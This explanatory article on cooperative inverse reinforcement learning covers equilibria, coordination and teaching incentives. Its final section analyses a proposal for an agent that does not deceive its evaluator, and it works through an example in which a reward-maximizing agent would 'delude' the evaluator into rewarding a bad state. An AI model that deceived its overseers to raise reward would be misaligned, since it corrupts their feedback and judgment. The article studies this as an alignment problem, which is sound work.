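# Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning: can an agent and its human evaluator both be optimal given true beliefs about each other?

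## The game, and what it means to be optimal given true beliefs about the other player

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a mathematical model of a person and a machine working toward the person's goal, which only the person knows at the start. Can both act optimally at the same time, each acting on a true belief about how the other behaves?

A woman wants coffee, and her household robot does not yet know how she likes it, or whether she likes it at all. If she makes herself a quick cup, the robot learns a little. If she slows down to show it where the spare beans are and what happens when the pot stays on the hot plate, it learns much more, but she drinks her coffee later. Whether the lesson is worth the delay depends on what the robot will infer from it, and what the robot should infer depends on whether she is teaching or just making coffee. In a 2019 forum exchange,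 someone who had proposed a non-deceiving AI system doubted that games of this kind in general have a pair of behaviours in which each player is optimal given true beliefs about the other. The standard form of the game does have such a pair, but variants need separate treatment.

The model grew out of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which scores outcomes, and searches for behaviour that scores well. IRL starts from observed behaviour, assumes it is optimal or nearly so, and searches for a reward function that would explain it. *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses a Bayesian version, in which a person with goals $\theta$ picks action $a$ in state $s$ with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta Q(s,a;\theta))$, where $Q$ is the long-run value of the action to her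 and $\beta$ measures how reliably she picks the better one. At $\beta = 0$ she acts at random. The learner uses Bayes' rule to infer $\theta$ from her actions.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the CIRL game and identified two flaws in IRL as a way of giving a machine the right goals. First, a robot that learns from a person who wants coffee, and adopts the inferred reward function as its own, will want coffee for itself. This is easy to repair by making the robot's objective the person's utility and letting it learn what that utility is. The second flaw is deeper. IRL assumes expert demonstration, in which the person acts as would be best if no robot were watching and learning, and this rules out lessons and explanations.

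### The game

CIRL treats both sides as players. The evaluator (the "human" or "principal" of the papers) knows her own utility. The agent (the "robot" or "assistant") acts to serve that utility without knowing it at the start. The game consists of:

- a set $S$ of world states;
- two sets of actions, $A_E$ for the evaluator and $A_A$ for the agent;
- a transition rule $T(s' \mid s, a_E, a_A)$, which gives the probability of each next state;
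- a set $\Theta$ of possible values for the utility parameter $\theta$, which fixes which outcomes are good;
- a single utility function $U(s, a_E, a_A; \theta)$, which scores both players;
- a prior $P_0(s_0, \theta)$, the probabilities of each starting state and parameter before any evidence arrives;
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which sets how much later utility counts.

The parameter $\theta$ can be a single number or something much more complex. *AssistanceZero* (2025), which uses the newer name "assistance game", gives the example of a programming task where $\theta$ is the set of tests that the finished code should pass.

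Play begins with a random draw of $s_0$ and $\theta$ from the prior. Only the evaluator sees $\theta$. At each step, both players see the current state, act, earn the same utility, and see what the other did. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the players move at the same time, while *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) has the evaluator move first and the agent reply.

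The agent earns the utility but never sees it, as the forum post *Biased reward-learning in CIRL* points out. If the agent could see the utility, it would have further evidence about $\theta$. Some variants do let the agent see it. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a repeated game in which the assistant sees the reward after each round and the evaluator's preference may change between rounds, so its results do not automatically transfer to the standard game.

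A policy is a rule that gives a player's next action for every history that the player may have seen:

$$\pi_E : (A_E \times A_A \times S)^* \times \Theta \to A_E, \qquad \pi_A : (A_E \times A_A \times S)^* \to A_A$$

The star stands for a sequence of any finite length. The two types differ only in $\Theta$, which lets the evaluator's action depend on what she wants, while the agent's may depend only on what it has seen.

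So an evaluator's policy also covers what she would have done had she wanted something else, and the agent needs that part. On seeing an action $a_E$, it updates by

$$P(\theta \mid a_E) \propto \pi_E(a_E \mid \theta)\, P(\theta),$$

and the first factor on the right is her policy, taken across every value of $\theta$. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac single this out as a distinctive feature of these games: what the agent learns from one action depends on the evaluator's whole policy. Reaching for the spare beans means little to a robot with no idea what she would have reached for had she wanted tea.

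### Best responses, in a game with paperclips

A player's best response to the other player's policy is a policy that maximizes expected reward under the first player's own beliefs about the world. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example small enough to work by hand. The evaluator makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. The agent watches and then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$, and both players start with a uniform prior over $\theta$ between 0 and 1.

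Suppose first that the evaluator gives an expert demonstration. She makes two staples if $\theta < 0.5$, two paperclips if $\theta > 0.5$, and one of each at exactly 0.5. An agent that knows this and sees two staples infers that $\theta$ lies somewhere below 0.5, with a mean of 0.25. Ninety staples are then worth 67.5 on average and fifty of each are worth 50, so it makes ninety staples. The same reasoning gives its other replies, and the evaluator now faces this menu:

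| Evaluator makes | Agent replies with | Total utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 90 staples | $92(1-\theta)$ |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | $51$ |
| 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | $92\theta$ |

The expert demonstration is no longer her best response to that agent. At $\theta = 0.49$ she slightly prefers staples, but making two staples leads to a total reward of 46.92, while making one of each item leads to 51. She loses 0.02 on her own two items but gains 4.1 on the agent's. Making one of each is optimal for her whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.446 to 0.554.

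The agent's best replies stay the same. If the human makes two staples, the agent can infer that $\theta$ is below 41/92, and making ninety staples is still best. If the human makes one of each, the agent can infer that $\theta$ is near the middle, where making fifty of each is best. Neither player can therefore gain by changing alone.

### From true beliefs to equilibrium

Two policies are mutually optimal when each is a best response to the other. Game theorists call such a pair a Nash equilibrium, and Hadfield-Menell, writing about CIRL, calls it a "pedagogic equilibrium". This is equivalent to each policy being optimal given true beliefs about the other.

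Let the evaluator follow $\pi_E$ and the agent follow $\pi_A$. Write $V_E$ and $V_A$ for the discounted utility that each player expects from a pair of policies, by its own probabilities. If the agent's belief about the evaluator is true, it believes that she follows $\pi_E$. If it is also optimal given that belief, then

$$V_A(\pi_E, \pi_A) \ge V_A(\pi_E, \pi_A') \quad \text{for every } \pi_A'.$$

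By the same reasoning on her side,

$$V_E(\pi_E, \pi_A) \ge V_E(\pi_E', \pi_A) \quad \text{for every } \pi_E'.$$

Those two lines are the definition of a Nash equilibrium. They don't mention beliefs because, when a player's belief about the other's policy is true, a best response to the belief is also a best response to the policy. Conversely, if two players are in equilibrium and have true beliefs about each other, both are optimal. So such beliefs and policies can coexist exactly when the game has a Nash equilibrium.

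*Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) found that the players need to know less about each other for this to hold than economists had supposed. If each player is rational, knows its own payoffs and knows the other's choice, the choices form an equilibrium. Neither has to know that the other knows, so the result doesn't require common knowledge, in which "she knows that it knows that she knows" and so on without end.

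They also handled the case where each player has only a conjecture about the other, meaning a probability distribution over what the other might do. With two players, the conjectures form an equilibrium if both players know the payoff functions, know that the other is rational, and know each other's conjectures, where to "know" something is to give it probability 1. The agent knows the evaluator's payoffs, knows her conjecture about it, and knows that she is rational, so any policy it thinks she might be following must be a best response to her conjecture. The same holds with the roles reversed. The equilibrium is between the conjectures, and the policies the two players actually follow need not be best responses to each other. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since two players can also reach an equilibrium by accident.

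### Beliefs about the other, beliefs about the world

None of this requires the players to agree about the world. Aumann and Brandenburger need a common prior only when there are three or more players. By a common prior, they mean that the players' probabilities differ only because they have observed different things. The standard CIRL game includes a common prior, since both players start from the same $P_0$ and know that they do.

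Without a common prior, two players with the same utility function can prefer different actions. Suppose the woman in the kitchen thinks the new beans are fresh and the robot thinks they are stale. Each may know the other's policy exactly. Both want her to have coffee she likes, but they disagree about which beans to use. In the notation above, $V_E$ and $V_A$ then differ, even though both players have the same $U$. Aumann and Brandenburger's framework allows for this, because a payoff in it can represent what a player expects to get.

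*Not Deceiving the Evaluator*, the proposal behind the 2019 exchange, has this looser structure. Its evaluator starts with her own prior over the state of the world, and its agent gives some probability to every computable prior she might hold. An argument that relies on the standard game's common prior therefore does not automatically apply to it.

### Four questions about a mutually optimal pair

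The office-supplies game shows the difference between four questions that are easy to confuse: whether such a pair exists, whether it is any good, whether the players can find it, and whether the evaluator is honest in it.

Of the four questions, the 2019 doubt directly concerns only existence. With a common prior, an equilibrium exists whenever some pair of policies earns the highest expected reward, because that pair is an equilibrium. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) states this for a broader class of games.

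An equilibrium can still earn less than the players could get. Suppose they use an inverted code, in which the evaluator makes two paperclips to ask for staples and the agent understands her. Neither gains by being the only one to abandon the code, so this pair of strategies is also mutually optimal. It earns 68.3 on average, while the straightforward equilibrium earns 69.3. An expert demonstration and the agent's best reply to it also earn more, 69, although that pair is not an equilibrium. Hadfield-Menell proved the general point with a different game, in which one equilibrium earns strictly less than another. True beliefs about the other player don't prevent this. In an example from Aumann and Brandenburger, each player correctly expects the other to take the worse of two matching options, so both get 1 when they could have had 2.

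The players also have to reach the same equilibrium. If the evaluator uses the straightforward code and the agent reads it as the inverted one, the average falls to about 25, less than the 51.5 they would earn if the agent ignored her and always made fifty of each. Researchers on human–AI teams call each equilibrium a "convention", as in *NestRL* (2026), and a person and a machine may follow incompatible ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described their best pair as what the two could achieve by coordinating perfectly before the evaluator saw $\theta$, and left open how independent players would arrive at it. The best pair can also be hard to compute. A single round with ten possible preferences and ten actions for each player has $10^{20}$ pairs of policies. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved that in their repeated game, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no efficient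 algorithm can guarantee more than about 63 per cent of what the best fixed pair would earn over the long run.

Honest reporting is a separate matter. It means that the evaluator states her utility as she judges it, regardless of how the agent will use the statement. The office-supplies game has no statements, and its closest equivalent to an honest report is the expert demonstration. In the best equilibrium, she departs from that demonstration at $\theta = 0.49$ by making one of each, but this doesn't deceive the agent, which correctly concludes that $\theta$ lies between 41/92 and 51/92. Under the inverted code, she makes paperclips because she wants staples, and the agent understands that too. If an evaluator with $\theta = 0.49$ showed her slight preference for staples directly, the agent from the best equilibrium would make ninety staples, and she would end up with 46.92 instead of 51.

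## The view that a mutually optimal pair always exists

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write, in a single sentence, that a CIRL game has a mutually optimal pair because the players share a utility function, so some equilibrium gets the most value out of the game. This argument relies on several assumptions, and a variant of the game that drops one of them may have no such pair.

### Why the best pair is stable

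In the standard game the players share a prior as well as a utility function, so both expect the same utility from any given pair of policies. Call this amount $V(\pi_E, \pi_A)$, and suppose that the pair $(\pi_E^*, \pi_A^*)$ has the highest $V$ of all. If the evaluator alone switches to another policy $\pi_E'$, the result is just another pair, and no pair beats the best one:

$$V(\pi_E', \pi_A^*) \le V(\pi_E^*, \pi_A^*).$$

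The same goes for the agent. Neither can gain by changing alone, so the pair is mutually optimal.

This reasoning fails when the players' interests conflict. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ. Whichever faces show, the loser would have won by turning her coin over, so the game has an equilibrium only if the players choose at random. A CIRL game doesn't need randomness, because both players receive the same reward.

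Although $V$ is an average over $\theta$, a pair that maximizes it also gives the evaluator an optimal policy once she has seen $\theta$, for example when she wants tea. Her policy has a separate entry for each value of $\theta$. If she could do better at some value that has positive probability, changing that entry alone would raise the average, and the pair would not have been the best. (When $\theta$ varies continuously, she might still do badly at isolated values, but their total probability is zero.) Similarly, the agent's policy is optimal after every history that has positive probability.

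The argument also requires that some pair has the highest value. If the sets of states, actions and parameters are finite and the game lasts a fixed number of steps, there are finitely many pairs of deterministic policies, so one of them must have the highest value. If the game instead goes on forever, a discount factor below 1 ensures that a best pair exists, because steps in the far future count for so little that a sequence of better and better pairs always has a limit that is at least as good. The 2016 definition allows a factor of exactly 1, which can make the total utility of an endless game infinite, but Hadfield-Menell later excluded that case.

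A mutually optimal pair may not exist when the set of actions is infinite. Suppose the agent may pick any number below 1, and the utility is the number it picks. A larger number is always available, so the agent has no best response and the game has no equilibrium. But this failure is mild if utility is bounded. For any $\varepsilon > 0$, the players can then find a pair whose utility is within $\varepsilon$ of the upper limit, so neither could gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing alone.

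The proof therefore depends mainly on the assumption that a single $V$ describes what both players expect. If they start from different priors, the pair that looks best to the human evaluator may not look best to the agent, and the proof no longer applies.

### One planner in place of two players

Finding the best pair can be harder than proving that one exists. For teams whose members see different things, the general problem is NEXP-complete, and the known algorithms take time that grows doubly exponentially with the size of the problem. Each member has to keep track of what the others may have seen, what they may think it has seen, and so on.

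CIRL games are easier because the evaluator's only secret is $\theta$ and the agent has no secrets at all. To exploit this, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues borrow a construction from the control theorists Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis. Imagine a coordinator who sees everything that both players see, but not $\theta$. At each step the coordinator gives the agent an action and gives the evaluator a decision rule,

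$$\delta : \Theta \to A_E,$$

which lists what to do for each possible value of $\theta$. The evaluator looks up her own value and acts accordingly. The coordinator sees her action and learns something about $\theta$.

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) give a kitchen example in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The evaluator wants either a sandwich or tomato soup, and the agent doesn't know which. At each step, each can prepare some bread, meat or tomatoes, or do nothing. The coordinator could tell the evaluator to prepare bread if she wants a sandwich and tomatoes if she wants soup, and tell the agent to prepare bread in either case.

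The coordinator's task is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of a single decision-maker who cannot see the whole state and acts on a belief about it. Each full state is a pair $(s, \theta)$, so there are $|S| \cdot |\Theta|$ states. For any pair of policies in the CIRL game, the coordinator has a policy with the same expected utility (Theorem 1 of the 2016 paper).

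The proof shows that the coordinator and the players can imitate each other. The agent's policy depends only on what the coordinator also sees, so the coordinator can work out what the agent would do and issue that action. For the evaluator, the coordinator takes the history $h$ and issues the rule $\delta(\theta) = \pi_E(h, \theta)$, which is the evaluator's policy with the history filled in. In the other direction, the coordinator uses only information that both players have, so each player can calculate the coordinator's instructions alone, and they don't need an actual coordinator. The coordinator's best policy therefore gives the best pair of policies for the players.

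Corollary 1 concerns what the players need to remember. In a POMDP, the decision-maker can act optimally on its current belief about the hidden state, without recalling the evidence that led to it. The coordinator and the agent have seen the same things, so they have the same belief about $\theta$. It follows that some optimal pair has the form

$$\pi_E^* : S \times \Delta(\Theta) \times \Theta \to A_E, \qquad \pi_A^* : S \times \Delta(\Theta) \to A_A,$$

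where $\Delta(\Theta)$ is the set of probability distributions over $\Theta$. The agent needs to know only the state of the world and its own belief about what she wants. The evaluator needs to know the state, what she wants, and what the agent currently believes she wants. She can calculate that belief, because she started from the same prior and has seen the same evidence. Teaching then becomes ordinary planning, with the agent's belief as one more thing that her actions can change.

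The drawback of the reduction is that the coordinator must choose among $|A_E|^{|\Theta|} \cdot |A_A|$ instructions at every step. In the kitchen, with four actions for each player, that makes 64 instructions for two recipes and 16,384 for six. Malik and colleagues found a way to avoid searching through all the evaluator's decision rules. A plan for the agent already specifies how it will respond to each thing the evaluator might do, and she knows the whole state, including $\theta$, so the planner can find her best action by comparing her options directly. It then has to choose only among the agent's $|A_A|$ actions, and the resulting policy is still optimal. Hadfield-Menell reports that in a version of the kitchen with two ingredients and three recipes, the time to find the best policy fell from 395 seconds to 0.11. The older method ran out of memory with four recipes, while the new one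 handled six in about a third of a second.

### The office-supplies game worked through

The game with paperclips and staples has a learning phase, in which the evaluator makes her two items, and a deployment phase, in which the agent acts alone.

The agent gets no more evidence once the deployment phase begins, so by Theorem 2 it should act as if $\theta$ were equal to its mean $m$ under the agent's belief. In this game, a batch of $p$ paperclips and $q$ staples is worth $\theta p + (1-\theta)q$, which is linear in $\theta$, so its expected value depends only on $m$. (If the utility were not linear in $\theta$, the agent would have to average the utility function.) Ninety staples are worth $90(1-m)$ in expectation and fifty of each are worth 50, so the agent should make ninety staples when $m$ is below 4/9, ninety paperclips when $m$ is above 5/9, and fifty of each in between.

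Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with an evaluator who makes two staples when $\theta$ is below 1/3. An agent that knows her policy and sees two staples acts as if $\theta$ were 1/6 and makes ninety staples, which it expects to be worth 75.

The evaluator's side of the game proves Theorem 3. Against an agent that expects an expert demonstration, she does best to make one of each for every $\theta$ between 41/92, where $92(1-\theta)$ falls to 51, and 51/92, where $92\theta$ rises to 51. An expert would do so only at exactly 0.5. Writing $\mathrm{br}(\pi)$ for the best response to a policy $\pi$, and $\pi^{\text{expert}}$ for the expert demonstration, there are games in which

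$$\mathrm{br}(\mathrm{br}(\pi^{\text{expert}})) \ne \pi^{\text{expert}}.$$

An evaluator who understands such an agent has a reason to break the assumption it relies on. The theorem applies only to some games. If the agent could not make fifty of each, it would only need to know whether $\theta$ was above or below one half. It could learn that from an expert demonstration, which would be the evaluator's best response.

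By Theorem 2, the agent has no reason to change its replies under her new policy. Two staples now imply a mean of about 0.22, still below 4/9, and one of each still implies 0.5.

How much do the two players gain from her new policy? With $\theta$ uniform between 0 and 1, the larger of $\theta$ and $1-\theta$ averages 3/4, so the expert demonstration and the agent's reply to it earn $92 \times 3/4 = 69$. The new policy improves on this only in the middle interval, which is 10/92 wide. The improvement is 5 at $\theta = 0.5$ and falls in a straight line to zero at each end, so on average it adds

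$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{10}{92} \times 5 = \tfrac{25}{92} \approx 0.27,$$

for a total of 69.27. If someone simply told the agent the value of $\theta$, the evaluator could make whichever items she preferred and the pair would earn 69.28. So her three possible actions convey nearly everything that the agent could use.

The gain over an expert demonstration is about 0.4 per cent, too small to be a strong argument for teaching. The gain is much larger in the kitchen game. Hadfield-Menell found that in the best pair for one version of that game, the evaluator starts on the tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Doing nothing wastes a turn, but the agent can't misread it, whereas bread or meat could go into either dish. Across the versions tested, the best pairs always made the right dish. When the evaluator ignored the agent's need to learn and the agent expected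 this, the pair failed up to half the time.

### A simulated teacher on a grid

For problems too large to solve exactly, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues devised an approximate version of the evaluator's best response and tested it in simulation. The evaluator steers a robot around a grid for half the available time while the agent watches. The agent then takes over from a random starting square. The reward at each square is a weighted sum of features, each strongest at one point and fading with distance. Both players know where those points are, but only the evaluator knows the weights, which make up $\theta$ and range from −1 to 1. The agent infers the weights using maximum-entropy IRL, a common method that assumes a person's chance of taking a route rises exponentially with its reward.

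An expert goes straight to the best square and stays there, which teaches the agent where that square is and little else. The instructive evaluator chooses the route $\tau$ that maximizes

$$\phi(\tau)^\top \theta - \eta\,\lVert \phi_\theta - \phi(\tau) \rVert^2.$$

Here $\phi(\tau)$ is the total of each feature along the route, so the first term is the reward she collects. The vector $\phi_\theta$ holds the totals the agent would expect from someone with her weights, and the second term penalizes routes whose totals differ from these. The number $\eta$ sets how much reward she will give up to be understood. In one example with two areas of high reward, the expert visits one and the instructive evaluator visits both.

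The researchers drew 500 random sets of weights and tried both kinds of evaluator on each, with either three or ten features. Their main measure was regret, the utility lost because the agent acts on its inferred weights and not the true ones. Hadfield-Menell gives the averages:

| Features | Measure | Expert demonstration | Instructive demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Regret | 11.3 | 0.2 |
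| 3 | Error in the inferred weights | 9.7 | 1.0 |
| 10 | Regret | 16.1 | 4.3 |
| 10 | Error in the inferred weights | 15.3 | 13.3 |

The instructive evaluator also did better on a third measure, which compares the routes that are likely under the inferred weights with those that are likely under the true weights. The F statistic was above 962 for all three measures, and a value near 1 would suggest no effect. With ten features, regret fell by almost three quarters although the inferred weights were only slightly more accurate. Teaching seems to have helped mainly with the weights that affect where the robot should go.

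Both players in this experiment were programs, and the agent used the same method of inference whichever evaluator it was watching. The results therefore show how much an evaluator can gain by adapting to a fixed learner. They don't show that the pair was mutually optimal, since an agent that knew the evaluator was teaching it might have done better by interpreting the route differently.

A second experiment varied how close to optimal the agent expected the evaluator to be. If the agent expects her to move at random, it learns nothing from her route. If it expects perfection, she cannot show it which weights are hers, because many different sets lead to the same ideal route. Regret was lowest between these extremes, when the agent expected her to be good but fallible and so could learn from small departures from the ideal route.

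### Several stable pairs

The existence argument shows that there is at least one mutually optimal pair, but there may be many. One of them in the office-supplies game is the reversed code, in which the evaluator makes two paperclips to ask for staples. An evaluator with a clear preference loses something under this code, because she has to make two items of the kind she wants less. If $M$ is the larger of $\theta$ and $1-\theta$, she gets $90M + 2(1-M)$, which averages 68. Making one of each is better for her when $\theta$ is between 39/88 and 49/88, and doing so in that range raises the average by 25/88, or about 0.28.

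| Evaluator and agent | Mutually optimal? | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| Someone tells the agent $\theta$ | Comparison only | 69.28 |
| Best pair | Yes | 69.27 |
| Expert demonstration and the agent's reply to it | No | 69.00 |
| Reversed code | Yes | 68.28 |
| Evaluator uses the normal code, agent reads the reversed one | No | 24.80 |

Other codes are possible because the evaluator's three signals can be matched to the agent's three replies in six ways. All six are mutually optimal once the evaluator adjusts her cut-off points, with averages from 68.28 to 69.27.

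Even an expert demonstration can be part of a stable pair if the expert breaks a tie differently. At $\theta = 0.5$ exactly, the human's three options are worth the same to her in isolation, so an expert could make two staples there. She would then never make one of each, and the agent would have no evidence about what that action meant. If the agent would respond to it with ninety staples, then at $\theta = 0.49$ making one of each would earn 46.90, while making two staples earns 46.92, so she has no reason to try it. The pair is stable at 69.00, and the players never discover the signal that would have earned them more. This is consistent with Theorem 3, in which the expert makes one of each at 0.5 and the agent knows what it means.

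In the office-supplies game, two players who each worked out the best pair would arrive at the same code, but some games have more than one best pair. Hadfield-Menell describes a game in which the evaluator demonstrates a route through terrain where several routes are equally good, whatever she thinks of lava. She is equally likely to like lava or to dislike it just as much. Later the agent must choose between a place with lava and a place without. If she picks her route at random, the agent can only guess, and neither of them can improve on this alone. If she takes one route when she likes lava and another when she doesn't, the agent can choose correctly every time. Swapping the two routes works equally well, so the game has two best pairs with opposite meanings, and the players can't choose between them by comparing their values. If each player picks a different pair, the agent chooses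 wrongly every time.

*Sequential Optimality and Coordination in Multiagent Systems* (Boutilier, 1999) had described the underlying problem for teams in general. The value of a situation depends on whether the players will coordinate once they are in it. If they don't know whether they will, they can't determine its value, and it is unclear what an optimal policy would be. Boutilier's solution was to let the players reason explicitly about their coordination mechanism by including its current state in the state of the world. They can then estimate their chances of coordinating and decide whether to take on a coordination problem or avoid it.

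The agent in the office-supplies game can avoid the problem by making fifty of each item whatever the evaluator does. Suppose it knows that she is using either the normal code or the reversed one, but isn't sure which. It does better by reading her signals in the normal way than by ignoring them only if it gives the normal code a probability of at least about 60 per cent. If it thinks the two codes are equally likely, it should ignore her, although the pair would have earned more than 68 by sharing either code.

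Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite Boutilier's work and distinguish computing the best pair from solving the game. Their reduction assumes someone can program both players to follow the same plan, which they call "clearly infeasible in reality". They suggest that the computed policies might help train people to be better teachers, but they leave the coordination problem unsolved.

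## The doubt: an evaluator with her own beliefs has reason to misreport

The proof that a best pair of policies exists requires both players to expect the same utility from any pair. In *Not Deceiving the Evaluator*, their expectations may differ because the agent and the evaluator see the same things but can start from different beliefs about the world. The agent also has to infer the evaluator's values from rewards that reflect both her preferences and her beliefs. The post was meant to remove the agent's reasons for deceiving the evaluator. The doubt arose in 2019, when a commenter on the post noticed that the evaluator might have a reason to deceive the agent.

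### Reward as evidence

Most reinforcement learning treats reward as the thing to maximize, which goes wrong when the person giving it is mistaken about what happened. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior* (2025) gives the example of a robot hand in front of a ball. A person believes the hand has grasped the ball and gives positive feedback. If the robot attributes the feedback to what it actually did, it learns to hold its hand in front of balls. It can attribute the feedback to grasping instead if it has an accurate model of what she believed.

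The agent in the 2019 post applies the same idea without knowing what the evaluator believes. It models the world as a "universal" POMDP, which contains every computable POMDP with countably many states, so its uncertainty about which world it is in becomes uncertainty about which state it started in. The agent considers every computable prior that the evaluator might have over that starting state, and every computable utility function over sequences of states.

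The agent believes that each step goes as follows:

1. The agent acts, and the world moves to a new state $s_t$.
2. Both players see an observation $o_t$, which depends only on that state.
3. The evaluator uses Bayes' rule to update her beliefs about which states the world has passed through.
4. She draws one sequence of states at random from those beliefs and enters its utility as the reward.

If $\bar{s}_{0:t}$ is the sequence she draws and $s_{0:t}$ is the one that really occurred, the reward is

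$$r_t = u(\bar{s}_{0:t}),$$

while the agent chooses its policy to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,u(s_{0:m})\,],$$

where $m$ is a fixed horizon and the expectation covers the agent's uncertainty about the starting state, her prior and her utility function. The reward depends on what she thinks happened, and the agent's objective depends on what did happen.

Reward doesn't appear in the second formula, but the agent still has reason to pay attention to it, because rewards help the agent find out which starting state, prior and utility function it faces. One commenter argued at first that the agent would ignore reward, since the best policy for any particular combination of these is the same whatever the evaluator does. The commenter then realized this was a mistake, because the agent doesn't know which combination it faces and so can't choose a separate policy for each.

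Another commenter worked out a small example with eleven states, numbered 0 to 10, and eleven actions with the same numbers. Each action takes the world to the state with its number, and both players see which state that is. The agent starts in state 0 and has two moves. It thinks the utility function is equally likely to be the sum of the numbers of the states visited or the negative of that sum.

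If the agent decides on both moves in advance, the two utility functions cancel and its expected utility is 0. Suppose that it instead moves to state 5 and waits for the reward. A positive reward means that high numbers are good, so it moves to 10, for a total of 15. A negative reward means that high numbers are bad, so it moves to 0, for a total of −5. The expected utility is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(15) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-5) = 5.$$

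Any first move except 0 does equally well, because its own reward averages to zero and its only other effect is to reveal the sign. Moving to 0 first earns 0 under both functions, so the agent learns nothing. An agent that knew the sign from the start would expect 10, while one that has to use its first move to find out expects only 5.

In this example, an agent that maximized reward would behave the same way, because the evaluator always knows the true state and her reward equals the true utility. The two designs lead to different behavior only when she may be wrong.

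The discussion compared the proposal with *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), which treats the reward function a designer writes as evidence about what the designer wants, interpreted in light of the training environment the designer had in mind. A robot that meets a new kind of terrain then has reason to be cautious, because the designer may never have considered it. The post's author thought the two agents would behave very similarly if the 2019 agent believed the evaluator was certain she was in the training environment. But the 2019 agent considers many other beliefs she might have.

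### Why the agent would not delude her

The post conjectures that such an agent does not try to deceive the evaluator, because it cares about the true states, and deceiving her would raise the reward without improving them. Deception would also make her rewards less useful as evidence, since they would concern a situation the agent isn't in. The agent therefore has a reason to reduce her uncertainty about the state.

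A commenter asked how the agent could deceive the evaluator, given that she sees every action and observation. It could exploit what she already believes. After a lifetime of experience, her beliefs look to the agent like a strange prior, with some oddly specific convictions. For instance, she may find it very implausible that she is in a "delusion box", where something manufactures all her observations. An agent that wanted high rewards could steer the world toward situations where her convictions mislead her.

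The author gave an example with seven states:

| State | What both players see | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| A, A′ and A″ | A | 0 |
| B | B | −1 |
| C | C | 10 |
| BC | C | −1 |
| D | D | 0 |

State BC looks like C but is as bad as B. States A and A″ look the same, but an action called "delude" has no effect in A″. The agent is almost certain that the world is in state A and that the evaluator gives A a probability of 1/9 and A″ a probability of 8/9.

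The example's full transition rules can be reconstructed from its probabilities. The following rules are such a reconstruction, and they reproduce the numbers in the example:

- From A or A″, "attempt" leads to C or B with equal probability.
- From A, "delude" leads to A′, and from A″ it does nothing.
- From A′, "attempt" always leads to BC.
- "Stay" keeps the world where it is, and "go" leads to D.

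The agent's best policy is to attempt straight away, then stay forever if it sees C and go if it sees B. The alternative is to delude, attempt and then stay forever. This takes the world to BC, but the evaluator sees C and has to decide how she got there. She thinks there was a 1/9 chance that the world started in A, in which case it is now in BC. She thinks there was an 8/9 chance that it started in A″, in which case "delude" did nothing and "attempt" had an even chance of reaching C. Bayes' rule gives

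$$P(\text{C} \mid \text{she sees C}) = \frac{\tfrac{8}{9}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}}{\tfrac{8}{9}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{9}} = \frac{4}{5}.$$

She therefore gives a reward of 10 four fifths of the time and −1 one fifth of the time, for an average of 7.8 per step. (The example treats each reward as the utility of the latest state alone.) The true utility is −1 at every step. Over ten steps, the two policies compare as follows:

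| Policy | Expected total reward | Expected total utility |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt, then stay or go | 49.5 | 49.5 |
| Delude, attempt, stay | 70.2 | −9 |

An agent that maximized reward would delude her whenever it had at least three steps to play. The agent in the post has no rule against deception. It doesn't need one here, because comparing the figures in the last column leads it to attempt at once.

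In the example, the agent is nearly certain of the utility function, but the author pointed out that this isn't necessary. The same reasoning applies if a state looks like a good one, is bad under many of the utility functions the agent considers, and seems unlikely to the evaluator in advance.

### A way the conjecture could fail

Some commenters thought the conjecture was hard to assess because "deception" and "the evaluator" are vague. The author replied that the agent can work without a formal definition of either term. The evaluator is whoever sits at the computer, looks at the history and enters rewards. "Deception" appears only in the argument about how the agent will behave, so a bad definition could invalidate the argument but would give the agent nothing to exploit.

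A more serious problem concerns which utility function the agent learns. One possible function scores each sequence of states by the reward a particular person would give on seeing the observations it produces. If that person is the evaluator, her rewards match this function by definition, so no reward can rule it out and the agent will always give it some probability. An agent that believed this function was her true utility would have an incentive to delude her, because its goal would be to get her approval.

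In the reconstructed example, the deluding policy scores 70.2 over ten steps under the rival function and −9 under the true one, while the other policy scores 49.5 under both. The agent would delude her if it gave the rival function a probability above about 74 per cent. It does not do so in the example because it is nearly certain of the true function. In general, whether the agent deludes her depends on the probability it initially gives each function and on whether the evidence favours one over the other.

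*Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* offers a related safeguard, but it doesn't remove this difficulty. The paper calls a learning process "uninfluenceable" if the reward function being learned depends only on the environment, so the agent's actions can't change it. It contrasts this with processes that an agent can manipulate, such as one that gives an algorithm a motive to tell a user a secret password while supposedly asking for it. The 2019 agent appears to meet the standard, since it treats the evaluator's utility function as fixed before its first action. But it would treat the rival function as fixed too, so it could still learn the wrong function even if it can't manipulate what it is learning.

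These safeguards all concern what the agent might do to the evaluator. They assume that she supplies her rewards the way the agent expects.

### Why she might mislead the agent

After reading the delusion example, a commenter asked about the evaluator's incentives. The agent does what is best according to its own prior, which may not be best according to the evaluator's. If she is rational and wants to improve the world as she understands it, she will enter whichever rewards make the agent follow the policy she thinks is best, rather than the rewards the scheme prescribes. She therefore has an incentive to deceive the agent about her prior, her utility function or both.

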